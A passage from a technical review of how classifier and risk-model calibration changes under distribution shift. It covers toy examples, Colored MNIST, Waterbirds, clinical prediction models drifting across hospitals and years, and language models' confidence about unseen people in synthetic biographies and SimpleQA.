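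A change in base rates would produce some of this error, because successes made up 57 percent of the unfamiliar videos and 41 percent of the familiar ones. If this were the only difference, a correct probability of 0.50 on the familiar videos would become 0.65 on the unfamiliar ones by Bayes' theorem. But a change in base rates alone would not affect how well the model ranks successes above failures, and the area under the curve, which measures this, fell from 0.993 to 0.890. The model also received less information about the unfamiliar videos, which lacked the final pictures from two extra cameras that came with the familiar ones.

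The low ECE on the community videos is only a partial counterexample. The model did transfer well to these videos, which came from many users whose other recordings Chen had excluded from training. But the sample left out 65 of 200 videos because the labeler could not tell whether the robot had succeeded, and those were presumably the hardest.

### Missing cues and misleading cues

Most of these tests change how pictures look. This can remove a cue or change what it indicates, and the tests don't separate these two problems.

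If fog hides cap color from the mushroom classifier, the stem is still right 75 percent of the time, so the correct confidence is 0.75. But training does not determine what the classifier will report, because every training mushroom had a visible color. The argument that minimizing log loss makes confidence match label frequencies applies only to combinations of cues that occur in the training data. The classifier might treat a gray cap as a sign of poison, safety or neither. It could therefore be overconfident or underconfident, and either result would be consistent with the idea that confidence reflects the validity of cues in training.

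A validity shift allows a sharper test of the account. Because the caps still look normal, the account predicts that confidence will hardly fall even though accuracy does.

Image damage can make a cue less reliable in ways the classifier can't detect. Suppose the fog makes half of the caps appear in one of the two familiar colors at random. The classifier can't tell which caps are affected, and the validity of color falls from 0.90 to 0.70. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that something similar happens in real image networks. They propose that networks use fine textures as shortcuts and make confident mistakes because changes of environment mainly alter those textures. They removed fine detail from some of the training pictures and added a step to protect calibration on familiar pictures.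 Their full method reduced a measure similar to ECE by 40 percent on tissue slides from other hospitals. This fits their explanation, but the method also changed the training loss, so we can't tell from the overall result how much of the improvement came from removing the textures.

Ovadia and colleagues' advertising test is closer to a validity shift than their tests with damaged pictures. Their network used 13 numbers and 26 categories to predict whether a person would click on an advertisement. They replaced each category, with some probability, with a random one. The network sorts categories into a fixed set of groups, so a random category usually lands in a group for which it has already learned a weight. The cue then looks normal but carries no information about the click.

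Ensembles, which had done very well on damaged pictures, did not improve ECE here. Their upper-quartile ECE was 0.141, against 0.135 for an ordinary network, although their Brier scores were better. Perhaps all ten networks, trained on the same data, learned the same cue validities and so did not disagree when those validities became outdated. Temperature scaling made ECE slightly worse.

### Digits whose color changes meaning

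Colored MNIST, the test from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, changes what a cue predicts without making the cue look unusual. The network must classify handwritten digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. Colored MNIST flips 25 percent of the labels at random, so shape can predict at most 75 percent of them correctly (*Fishr*, 2021). It also colors the digits red or green so that color is a better cue than shape in both training environments but is right only 10 percent of the time in the test environment. Shape and color have the same validities as the two cues that Kamath and colleagues analyzed.

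Based on the earlier arithmetic for two cues, a network trained on both environments would have an ECE of about 0.04 in each training environment and 0.64 in the test environment. A network that did not use color and always had a confidence of 0.75 would have an ECE of zero in all three.

Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of trained networks on this test. Ordinary networks were worse calibrated in the test environment than in training, as the account predicts. They also tried five variants of invariant risk minimization, a method meant to make a network rely only on cues that relate to the label in the same way in every training environment. Four of the variants had similarly low ECE in training and in the test. When they strengthened the penalty in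 the basic variant, ECE in the test fell further.

These results suggest that an ordinary network is poorly calibrated because it relies on color, since methods designed to reduce that reliance also reduce ECE. A low ECE alone can't prove this, because a network that guessed at random and always reported 0.5 would also be calibrated in every environment. A network that has switched from color to shape must also have accuracy close to 75 percent in both training and test.

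Training accuracy would fall from about 85 to 75 percent even if a network switched perfectly from color to shape. Yoshida and Naganuma observed that test accuracy rose as training accuracy fell, and took this as a sign that the variants had failed to find the right cues, but only a larger drop in training accuracy would show that the method had failed.

### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds tests classifiers on more natural pictures. Its makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests, lakes or the ocean, as *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes. A classifier has to distinguish waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, from landbirds. In training, 95 percent of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background, but only half do in the test.

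*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) lists the number of training pictures in each group.

| Bird | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

By these counts, 85 percent of the training pictures with a water background show a waterbird. In the test set only 22 percent do, which is the same as the share of waterbirds among all test pictures. The background therefore no longer helps predict the type of bird, although water looks the same as it did in training.

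In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) used prediction sets to study confidence in each of the four groups. The classifier gives a set of labels instead of one answer, and the set should include the right label at a chosen rate, here 90 percent. A label is included if its score passes a threshold, which they chose using pictures with known labels. In both the labelled pictures and the test pictures, 95 percent of the birds were on matching backgrounds.

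In one setting, the sets from an ordinary classifier included the right label for 89 percent of all test pictures, but for only 51 percent of waterbirds on land. For the rest of these birds, the classifier scored "waterbird" too poorly for the set to include it. The group made up only 2.5 percent of the pictures, so its low coverage had little effect on the overall figure. When Octadion and colleagues used a separate threshold for each group, coverage of the worst group rose to about 85 percent without any change to the classifier. This correction requires knowing or predicting each picture's background, much as the base-rate correction for chest X-rays requires knowing which patients have a drain.

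A poor result for one of these groups does not by itself show that a classifier is badly calibrated, because the groups are defined partly by the correct label. The mushroom classifier is perfectly calibrated in its training wood, yet it is wrong about every mushroom there whose color is misleading, with a mean confidence of 0.80. Calibration there only requires that these mistakes balance against the cases where color is right. In the Waterbirds test set, half of the backgrounds are misleading, instead of one in twenty as in training, so a classifier that relies on the background will no longer be calibrated overall.

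Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, examined two versions of CLIP and one of SigLIP, all vision-language models, without training them on Waterbirds. The models compare a picture with short descriptions, such as "a photo of a" followed by a species name. Sahoo and colleagues measured confidence as the difference between the scores for "waterbird" and "landbird". They set a threshold so that each model would answer for about 80 percent of the pictures and decline the rest.

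Models answered 13.3 to 22.0 percentage points fewer of the pictures in the least-answered group than they did overall. At an overall rate of 80 percent, a 22-point gap means a model answered only 58 percent of that group. Sahoo and colleagues also pasted the same bird onto different backgrounds and found that the confidence measure changed. This is better evidence than a comparison between groups, because the birds in different groups might differ in difficulty.

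The two-cue classifier also became less confident when its cues disagreed, but not by enough when color was no longer a valid cue. The models here show signs of the same problem. In one version of CLIP, 28.1 percent of the answers in the group with the most errors were wrong. The figure would have been 22.7 percent under a rule that declined the same number of pictures and had the same overall error rate but ignored the groups. Five of the six combinations of model and prompt showed such an excess.

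Sahoo and colleagues also tried using only the score of the winning label as confidence. This reduced the gaps to between 4.0 and 6.2 points but raised the overall error rate by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, which contains photographs of 60 kinds of objects in six common settings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points and did not consistently narrow the gaps.

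## Clinical risk models moved to new hospitals and later years

Hospitals use predicted risks to decide who gets a test, a treatment or closer attention, and they often learn later whether the predicted event happened. Researchers can therefore use hospital records to measure how calibration changes under shifts they did not design.

Clinical models usually give the risk of an event rather than confidence in an answer. As with the robot videos, the two can err in opposite directions. When an event is rare, a risk that is too high makes the model underconfident in the answer "no event". In this section, overprediction means risks are too high. Discrimination, the counterpart of resolution, is how well the risks separate patients who have the event from those who don't. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), here based on pairs of patients in which one has the event and the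 other doesn't.

### A network that could recognize the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and reserved X-rays from a group of hospitals in Indiana for external testing. Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2 percent had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 percent at NIH and 1.0 percent in Indiana.

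In the pooled data from NIH and Mount Sinai, the hospital was a strong cue to pneumonia. Ranking X-rays by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to recognize the hospital was right for more than 99.9 percent of the test X-rays from these two hospitals. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right helped, but most other parts of the image could also be used to identify the hospital.

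A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone. The combined AUC is higher because it includes many comparisons between a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, which the network can get right by recognizing the hospital. On X-rays from Indiana, its AUC was 0.815, no worse than the 0.725 and 0.756 of networks trained on a single hospital, so the main problem was that the combined test overstated its performance.

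To isolate the effect of the hospital cue, Zech and colleagues built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every dataset, 5 percent of patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital differed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai (%) | Pneumonia at NIH (%) | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
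| 5 | 5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia in the training data, the better the networks did on familiar hospitals and the worse they did in Indiana. In the two most extreme sets, ranking X-rays by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76. That cue cannot help in Indiana, and it does harm if a network gives a higher risk to X-rays that happen to look like Mount Sinai's. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the differences within the last column are uncertain. The differences between the last two columns are more certain, and were statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets.

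*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of hip fractures that found similar cues. A network had an AUC of 0.78 on ordinary test X-rays. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, pain and other personal characteristics, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the priority of the X-ray order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance.

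### Two measures of miscalibration

The observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) is the number of events divided by the sum of the predicted risks. A ratio of 0.5 means that half as many events happened as the model predicted.

The calibration slope shows whether differences between patients' predicted risks are the right size. To find it, an analyst fits

log odds of the event = a + b × log odds of the predicted risk,

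where b is the slope. If b is below 1, the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an a of zero, for example, a predicted 90 percent corresponds to an actual 75 percent, and a predicted 10 percent to an actual 25 percent. The intercept, a, shows whether risks are too high or too low overall, and analysts often estimate it with b fixed at 1.

For the two-cue mushroom classifier, one can calculate how both measures respond to each kind of shift.

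| Change from the training wood | O:E for "poisonous" | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous share falls from 50 to 20 percent (label shift) | 0.67 | 1 |
| Cues disagree more often (covariate shift) | 1 | 1 |
| Cap color becomes useless (validity shift) | 1 | 0.19 |

*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* interprets the measures in much the same way. If the slope stays near 1 but the intercept moves away from zero, the level of risk has changed but the relative weights of the patient characteristics still apply. If the slope moves away from 1, the weights no longer fit.

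Zech and colleagues found slopes from 0.047, for a network trained at Mount Sinai and used at NIH, to 10.4, for one trained at NIH and used at Mount Sinai. These are probably slopes on a plot of actual against predicted probability, where a difference in base rates directly changes the slope. If pneumonia looked the same in both hospitals, a correct risk of 50 percent at Mount Sinai would correspond to 2.3 percent at NIH.

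### Kidney injury in veterans' hospitals

Calibration can also fail in the hospitals where a model was trained. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) used 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals to build seven models that predict a sudden loss of kidney function during a hospital stay. The models included logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and a neural network. The researchers then tested them on patients from each of the next nine years.

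Discrimination remained stable in all seven models, with AUCs of roughly 0.75 according to Van Calster and colleagues, but all overpredicted risk. Overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and neural network.

Davis and colleagues looked for causes by comparing the drift with changes in the patients over the same years. The share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7 to 6.2 percent, and this fall was strongly linked to the growing overprediction. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) classes the fall as label shift. Under pure label shift, a patient with a predicted risk of 20 percent should have had an actual risk of about 16.5 percent by the end. In a simulation in *Dynamic Updating of Clinical Survival Prediction Models in a Rapidly Changing Environment* (2023), an unchanged model showed the pattern expected from label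 shift. As the yearly event rate fell from 5 to 2 percent, the model's calibration intercept moved steadily away from zero, while its slope stayed within 0.02 of 1.

The associations between patient characteristics and kidney injury also changed, which is a validity shift. Over the same period, the seven models' calibration diverged. This makes sense if the models weighted the same cues differently, because a change in one cue would then affect some models more than others.

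A change in patient mix is covariate shift, which does not harm an ideal model. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) found that such changes did affect models that predicted death within 30 days of admission, though the random forest, the neural network and one form of logistic regression were affected less. This kind of drift suggests that a model fitted some kinds of patients badly from the start, and that those patients became more common.

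These categories are less distinct in real data than in the mushroom example. A fall in the event rate is pure label shift only if patients with and without kidney injury each have the same mix of characteristics as before. The veterans were getting older, and more of them had diabetes or cancer, which one would expect to raise their risk. Fewer had kidney injuries, and better prevention might explain this, but then similar patients would have a lower risk than before, which is concept shift.

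EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated risk in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. According to Van Calster and colleagues, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6 to 7.6 percent over that period, while actual mortality fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. The ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) therefore fell from 0.73 to 0.37. The model predicted higher risks because patients had become older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, but improvements in care may have made these characteristics less dangerous. The AUC showed no consistent decline.

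### Deployed models in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly confirm that calibration can fail while discrimination holds. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, followed a Veterans Health Administration score that estimates the risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days for more than five million people. The event rate fell from 3.8 percent for the December 2016 scores to 3.0 percent for the December 2020 scores, but the mean predicted risk was 3.7 percent both times. The ratio of observed to expected events (O:E) fell from about 1.0 to 0.8, while the AUC remained stable.

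Among patients in the top tenth of risk, 18.3 percent had the event at the start and 14.3 percent at the end. If this group had kept the same share of all events, the lower overall event rate alone would have reduced the 18.3 percent to 14.5 percent. Label shift, or something very like it, therefore accounts for nearly all of this decline. Retraining the model without the inputs that had changed most did not reduce the drift. Most of the decline came with the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people may have stayed away from hospitals, so fewer events do not necessarily mean better health.

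In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) found a different pattern in four systems that one large healthcare organization used unchanged for 18 to 24 months.

| System | Slope before use | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later | AUC before use | AUC, first 6 months | AUC, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Sepsis | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
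| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Outcomes predicted from scans | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Event rates varied by less than one percentage point in each system, so label shift cannot explain much of the decline. Slopes fell as more inputs were missing or arrived late, and the decline was more closely associated with these changes than with changes in the patients. On the wards, the gaps were largest in recent vital signs, unfinished laboratory tests and nursing notes. A model without a recent blood test lacks a cue it had in training, like the mushroom classifier in fog. The scan-based system was an exception to the usual order because its AUC fell early. Its AUC also fell by more than any other system's.

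Studies of single models show both patterns too. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* reports a slope of 0.994 on later patients, so the weights still fitted, but the patients' odds of the outcome were about a third higher than predicted. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* reports a slope of 0.859, not significantly different from 1, for aortic repair patients at a second hospital. Their odds of a long stay were about five times as high as predicted, possibly because the hospitals had different discharge policies. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a thyroid cancer model failed on both measures at an outside center, with a slope of 0.304 and an O:E of 0.613, although its AUC was close to 0.90.

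A low slope does not prove a validity shift, because overfitting also makes predictions too extreme. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* reports a slope of 0.58 among 152 later patients, although neither the outcome rate nor the six predictors had measurably changed. Small samples also make the measures uncertain. *Incremental Predictive Value of Post-Baseline Surgery and the Impact of Temporal Coding* reports an O:E of 1.27 (interval 0.93 to 1.88) for 123 later patients with a heart valve infection.

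Some older findings do not generalize. Predicted risks can be too low as well as too high, as the COPD and aortic repair models show, and random forests do not always drift less than regression. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression kept calibration slopes of about 1 on later patients, while two tree-based methods had slopes between 0.88 and 0.93.

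Discrimination can collapse too. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models of chronic kidney disease that had separated 61 test patients perfectly. On outside patients, the best model had an AUC of 0.579 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.680. The loss of cues is a more likely cause than the fall in disease prevalence, from 62.5 to 23.7 percent, which the paper names as the most direct cause. The outside data lacked seven of the 24 features, and the researchers had filled them in with typical values from the training data. A change in prevalence alone does not lower the AUC, and a calibrated model that separates patients perfectly gives risks of 0 or 1, which a new base rate would not change.

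### A treatment threshold of 20 percent

Suppose doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is at least 20 percent. This threshold is right if the benefit of treating a patient who would have had the event is four times the harm of treating one who would not, because the expected benefit and harm are then equal at a risk of 20 percent. The example below uses four groups of 100 patients each to compare correct predictions with predictions that are double and half the correct risk.

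| True risk | Events without treatment | Treated at correct risks | Treated at doubled risks | Treated at halved risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | no | no | no |
| 15% | 15 | no | yes | no |
| 30% | 30 | yes | yes | no |
| 45% | 45 | yes | yes | yes |

With doubled risks, doctors also treat the 15 percent group. If treating one patient who did not need it counts as a harm of 1, treating this group gives a benefit of 15 × 4 = 60 and a harm of 85, a net loss of 25. With halved risks, doctors leave the 30 percent group untreated, which avoids a harm of 70 but gives up a benefit of 30 × 4 = 120, a net loss of 50.

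The order of patients by predicted risk is the same in all three cases, so the AUC is also the same and would not reveal either mistake. A hospital could avoid the problem by treating the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk, because doubling or halving every prediction doesn't change which patients those are. But it would then treat the same number of patients even when the disease became rarer.

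### Causes that change together

None of these studies observed a single cue losing validity while everything else stayed the same. Most of Zech and colleagues' Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The software that labeled the Mount Sinai X-rays also counted cases in which a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Some of the difference between the pneumonia rates of 34 and 1 percent therefore comes from labeling. The experiment with equal overall rates did not remove the differences in patients or labeling.

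Record keeping can change a cue's validity even when the disease stays the same. *Against reflexive recalibration* gives the example of family history, which some clinics might record only if a relative's disease was severe. A recorded family history would indicate a higher risk at those clinics than at clinics that record every case.

The published evidence is also a small and perhaps unusual sample. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* cites a review which found that researchers had rarely tested kidney injury models on outside patients or reported calibration.

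Van Calster and colleagues and Kopanitsa both point out that using a model can also change the outcomes researchers later use to check it. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 30 percent risk without treatment for a group of patients, and doctors treat them and halve that risk. Only 15 percent have the event, so O:E is 0.5 and the model seems to overpredict by a factor of two. If the hospital then halved the predictions to match, these patients would fall below the 20 percent threshold and no longer get the treatment that lowered their risk.

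## Language models trained on linked surnames and personal facts

With invented training data, researchers can change the validity of one cue while keeping everything else the same, which they cannot do with hospital records. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented people whose surnames predicted facts such as their birthplace, and chose how reliable the prediction was. They trained language models on these people's biographies, then asked the models about people who had not appeared in training.

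Names are useful cues in real life too. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) describes a method in which a language model predicts a person's nationality by recalling famous people with similar names. The right nationality was among the method's top three guesses for 88.5 percent of names. This makes it hard to tell whether a model's correct answer comes from stored facts about a person or from the name alone. According to *E-BERT* (2019), when BERT, an early language model, correctly gives French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, the reason may be only that his name sounds French. Guessing from the name fails for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name.

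### Invented people

The data follow a format from *Physics of Language Models* (2023), which drew nearly all of each person's details independently at random. In such data, a name doesn't help the model predict these details until it has learned facts about that person.

Wang and colleagues invented 20,000 people, each with a first, middle and last name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and city of work. One of them, Gracie Tessa Howell, was born in Camden, New Jersey, on April 15, 2081. The researchers then assigned each surname a value of an attribute, such as a particular birthplace. The parameter ρ (rho) is the probability that the surname determines the person's attribute. If everyone else gets one of m values at random, the surname's training validity is

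ρ + (1 − ρ) / m,

which is close to ρ when there are many possible values.

The models learned from 50 differently worded biographies of each of 10,000 people, then from 30 questions and answers about each of 5,000 of them. Wang and colleagues trained small models from scratch and also continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing model, on a mixture of web text and the biographies.

The table shows an ideal model's confidence about an attribute with 100 possible values. The model has memorized everyone in its training data and predicts the attribute for unseen people only from their surnames. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model. For a one-token answer (a token is a word or part of a word), it is 1 divided by the token's probability, so low perplexity means high confidence.

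| ρ | Confidence, known people | Confidence, unseen people | Perplexity, known people | Perplexity, unseen people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.010 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.505 | 1 | 1.98 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.901 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.990 | 1 | 1.01 |

The difference between known and unseen people shrinks quickly as ρ rises, but it disappears only when ρ reaches 1.

### More informative surnames

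As ρ rose, the real models' answers about unseen people matched the surname rule more often, so their cue utilization increased with the cue's training validity, as the account predicts.

Wang and colleagues tested whether several signals could separate answers about known people from answers about unseen ones. The signals included perplexity, entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) and linear probes of internal states. Detection got worse as ρ rose, both in the models trained from scratch and in SmolLM2. The area under the curve (AUC) and accuracy both fell, as did the share of unseen people that a detector caught while wrongly flagging at most 5 percent of known ones.

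The ideal model's perplexity would still separate the two groups perfectly at a ρ of 0.9, so sensible use of surnames cannot fully explain the decline. But the difference between the groups would be small, and noise in a real model's probabilities could easily hide it. Exceptions may also contribute, since about one known person in ten does not fit the surname rule at this ρ. A model might be less confident about that person's true birthplace than about a guess for a stranger.

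The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues linked the wording of a question to the person's profession. Without the link, perplexity separated the two kinds of answers almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 1.0. As the link got stronger, perplexity's AUC fell sharply, and most of the other detectors got worse too.

Increasing model size from about 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not solve the problem. That makes sense, because a surname is equally informative to large and small models, and using it lowers the training loss of both.

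Wang and colleagues also tried to teach the models to refuse questions about unknown people. These questions, with "I don't know" as the correct answer, made up 12 percent of the fine-tuning data. As ρ rose from 0 to 0.9, the models refused fewer questions about other unknown people. The models also gave fewer correct answers about known people, mostly because they refused to answer. Known and unknown people share surnames, so this training may have taught the models two incompatible responses to the same cue. Learning to refuse questions about one attribute did not carry over to the others, even when ρ was zero.

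A model can become overconfident about strangers even when surnames carry no information. In that case, a model whose confidence reflects cue validities should give each birthplace a probability equal to its share of the population. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How do language models learn facts?* using invented biographies without a surname rule. Early in training, their model behaved as predicted. Once it began to learn facts about individuals, it also became overconfident about people who were not in its training data, though less confident than about people who were. Its loss on unseen people became worse than that of a model that used only how common each answer was.

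This overconfidence did not come from a cue that was valid in training. An unseen name is a new input, so training does not determine the model's confidence on it, as with the mushroom classifier in fog. Some of the confidence at every value of ρ in Wang and colleagues' experiment may have had the same cause.

### People without a birthplace

Whether the models' confident guesses were miscalibrated depends on how Wang and colleagues made and labeled the test questions. For the models trained from scratch, they took 2,000 people from the training biographies and created 2,000 strangers by changing those people's middle names. They asked the models where each person was born. The strangers had no birthplace, so no answer about them could be right, and every answer counted as a hallucination, a plausible but made-up answer. For SmolLM2, they used 2,000 random people who had not appeared in training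 and also counted every answer about them as a hallucination.

The detectors therefore had to separate known people from unknown ones, not right answers from wrong ones. Suppose Wang and colleagues had instead given 1,000 unseen people birthplaces using the surname rule, with a ρ of 0.9 and 100 possible places. The ideal model would get about 901 of them right and report a confidence of 0.901 for each, so it would be perfectly calibrated. But it would have no resolution among these people, because its confidence would be the same for the 99 or so errors as for the right answers. The judge who always relied on cap color was in the same position in the training wood.

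Wang and colleagues' labeling in effect sets the surname's validity at deployment to zero. Under that labeling, the same model would be wrong about all 1,000 people and overconfident by 0.901. The experiment shows that a valid cue can make guesses look like knowledge, but not that the guesses were less reliable than the models' confidence implied.

One could measure calibration by assigning birthplaces to some unseen people by the old rule and to others at random. With a ρ of 0.9, the account predicts a confidence of about 0.9 for both groups, but accuracy should be about 90 percent in the first and 1 percent in the second. Any difference in the models' confidence between the groups would have to come from something other than the surnames.

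A surname-based guess can still reasonably count as a failure, because someone who asks where a particular person was born usually wants a fact about that person, not the most common birthplace of people with the same surname. For that purpose, "I don't know" can be the better answer even when a guess would be right 90 percent of the time.

Changing only the middle name may also cause the model to confuse the stranger with the original person. That confusion cannot explain the decline in SmolLM2, because its test used new people instead of altered ones.

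### Why generalizing makes a learner confident about strangers

Wang and colleagues also proved a theorem about learners that predict a label, +1 or −1, from similar training examples. In their model, inputs are points, with similar inputs close together. A share ρ of the inputs lies in a patterned region, where 99 percent of the labels are +1 in one half and 99 percent are −1 in the other. Everywhere else the two labels are equally likely, so the learner can do better than chance there only by memorizing.

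The learner uses kernel regression, which predicts a label by combining the labels of training examples, usually giving nearby ones the most influence. The prediction's sign is the answer, and its distance from zero is the confidence. For an unseen input, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the average label of inputs like it. This average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98 in one half of the patterned region and −0.98 in the other half. Outside the region it is zero.

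A detector flags an answer as a hallucination if its confidence is below a fixed threshold. The table gives the approximate confidence of three learners trained on a lot of data.

| Learner | Seen, patterned | Unseen, patterned | Seen, elsewhere | Unseen, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over similar cases | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Only memorizes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Memorizes and generalizes | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0 |

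In the patterned region, the averaging learner is as confident about people it has not seen as about those in its training data. Outside that region, it does not recall even its training examples.

Detection is easy with a learner that only memorizes. Its neighborhood is so small that no other training example falls inside it, so it predicts zero for nearly every new input. But it can't generalize to new cases, even where the pattern holds 99 percent of the time.

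The third learner resembles a language model. It fits a smooth curve through the general pattern and adds a narrow spike at each training example, so it reproduces every training label and still generalizes well. The proof relies on earlier results showing that, under certain conditions, this learner's average squared distance from the best predictions approaches zero as training data increase. When that distance is tiny, only a few inputs can have predictions far from the best ones, so confidence is close to 0.98 for nearly all unseen inputs in the patterned region. A detector with any threshold below 0.98 misses these inputs.

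The restriction on the threshold matters because this learner has a confidence of exactly 1 on its training examples. In the limit, a threshold of 0.99 would therefore separate them from strangers. A real model's probabilities are probably too noisy for a gap of 0.02 to be useful. But if the pattern held in only 90 percent of cases, the best prediction for strangers would be 0.80, and the gap would be ten times as wide.

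The theorem also counts every confident answer about an unseen input as a detection failure, even a correct one. With two equally common labels, a prediction of 0.98 corresponds to a validity of 0.99, by the earlier conversion between correlation and probability. The learner is right about 99 percent of unseen cases in the patterned region, so it is calibrated there. The theorem therefore supports the idea that confidence about new cases reflects a cue's training validity.

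In the theorem, ρ is the share of cases that follow a pattern, so raising it makes confident guesses more common without making each guess more confident. Suppose a detector ranks all seen cases above unseen ones outside the patterned region but does no better than chance inside it. Its AUC is (1 − ρ) + ρ/2 = 1 − ρ/2, which falls from 1 to 0.5 as ρ rises from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues also found that the AUC fell steadily as ρ rose in simulations with a small neural network. They extend the theorem to language models, arguing that extremely wide networks behave like kernel regression. Language models in use have limited width and learn by minimizing log loss, so the theorem is more of an analogy than a proof for them.

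### Co-occurrence in SimpleQA

Nobody sets ρ in the text used to train commercial models. To look for the same effect in these models, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). In place of ρ, they measured how often the people, places and other entities in a question occur together with the answer. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of texts that contain both terms divided by the number that contain at least one. If one term occurs in 1,000 texts, another in 500, and both in 100, the similarity is 100/1,400, or about 0.07.

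In tests of GPT-5 and three open-weight models, greater co-occurrence was associated with higher stated confidence and more agreement among repeated answers to the same question.

A model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. It answered "Association for Computing Machinery", but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The term "computer scientist" had a similarity of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model relied on the general link between computer scientists and the association instead of on facts about Adve. But Adve's own name was also more similar to the wrong answer, at 0.0006 against 0.0002.

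Co-occurrence is a rough substitute for ρ because it does not measure how often an association gives the right answer. Two terms may often occur together because the fact linking them is true and well known. Confidence should then rise with co-occurrence, which is a problem only if accuracy does not rise as much. The SimpleQA results are also correlational, since Wang and colleagues did not change the models' training data.

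SimpleQA is also not a representative sample of factual questions. Its question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models, usually versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong. This is similar to how quiz writers pick questions that mislead people, though a question could pass even if three of the four models answered it correctly.

This selection lowers another model's accuracy more when models make the same mistakes. Suppose an association gives the right answer to 80 percent of the questions people might ask. If the four models and a fifth one all follow it, only the exceptions pass the filter, and the fifth model gets every remaining question wrong. If the models' errors are independent and all the questions are equally hard, the fifth model's accuracy stays at 80 percent after filtering.

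Wei and colleagues checked whether SimpleQA was hard only for OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9 percent of the questions correctly and declined 35.0 percent, while GPT-4o answered 38.2 percent correctly and declined almost none. The questions were hard for both, but these figures don't establish whether the models shared misleading associations or simply lacked obscure facts.

The way SimpleQA's questions were selected makes it a poor guide to how often confident answers are wrong in ordinary use, but it does not make overconfidence inevitable. Wei and colleagues found that stated confidence was too high in the models they tested for calibration. But when they asked each question 100 times, accuracy rose with the share of answers that agreed, and for o1-preview the two were about equal. Agreement can therefore be informative across the whole set but misleading on questions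 where a strong association points to a wrong answer.

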